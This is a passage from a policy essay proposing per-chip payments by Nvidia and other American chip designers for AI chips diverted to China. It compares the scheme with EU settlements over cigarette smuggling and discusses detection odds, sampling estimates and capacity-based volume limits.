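Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and brings Nvidia $22,500 in gross profit, and officials detect one diverted chip in four. When chips are plentiful, the payment would have to exceed $90,000 per detected chip to make diverted sales unprofitable on average. In a shortage, Nvidia would lose only about $540 by refusing the sale, because it could sell the chip to someone else, so a payment of about $2,200 would be enough. The $90,000 payment is above today's maximum civil fine, which would be $60,000 for this chip, so Congress would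 have to allow it.

Chips are easier to trace than cigarettes. Each is worth far more than a case of Marlboros, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips hold cryptographic keys that identify them. Nvidia would also find it much harder than Philip Morris did to blame counterfeiters, because nobody else can make a working copy of its best chips. An independent laboratory should still verify the keys, so that the company does not decide which chips it must pay for.

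Diverted chips would be harder to find than smuggled cigarettes, because American officials cannot seize servers in Shenzhen the way European customs officers could seize cigarettes where smugglers meant to sell them. They would have to rely on intercepting shipments and inspecting the original buyers. If a data centre had bought 10,000 chips and inspectors could not find 10 of 100 chosen at random, the best estimate would be that 1,000 were missing. With a sample that small, the true number could easily be anywhere from 500 to 1,750, so officials should check more chips before sending a bill.

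Designers, like distributors that report diversion, would need a large discount for reporting a missing chip first. Officials would still have to carry out enough inspections of their own.

The EU's volume limit might be the most useful rule to copy. For chips, the rough equivalent of smokers' demand is the power and cooling available in a country's data centres. If Malaysian data centres had room for 100,000 more chips and buyers there ordered 200,000, Nvidia would have to refuse half the orders or find out who was overstating their capacity. Such a limit might have caught Megaspeed, whose reported imports exceeded what its declared sites could hold.

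Chip smugglers would also find it harder to switch products than cigarette smugglers, who could replace Marlboros with cheap whites because many factories can make cigarettes. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The payment would still need to apply to AMD and other American designers, or smugglers would switch to chips from whichever designer did not have to pay.

The harm from diverted chips is much harder to repair than the loss of cigarette tax. A payment equal to the unpaid tax roughly makes up the government's loss, but a payment to the US Treasury would not undo any military advantage that China gained from the chips. Chips also stay useful for much longer. Ten million cigarettes last 100,000 pack-a-day smokers five days, while a diverted cluster of 10,000 chips can train models for years, and the models can outlast the chips.

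Small shipments matter more for chips than for cigarettes, for the same reason. Smokers soon use up a load of 40,000 cigarettes, but 250 loads of 40 chips can be combined into a cluster of 10,000. A minimum size like the EU's would therefore be a mistake.

The final buyer may also have a government's support. Smokers have little reason to buy smuggled cigarettes that cost as much as legal ones, so smugglers have to charge less. They can charge more than the legal price to a Chinese military laboratory that cannot buy the chips lawfully, and the laboratory's government has no reason to help American investigators find the chips. Payments could make designers more careful about whom they supply, but stopping sales to such a buyer would depend mainly on checks before delivery.
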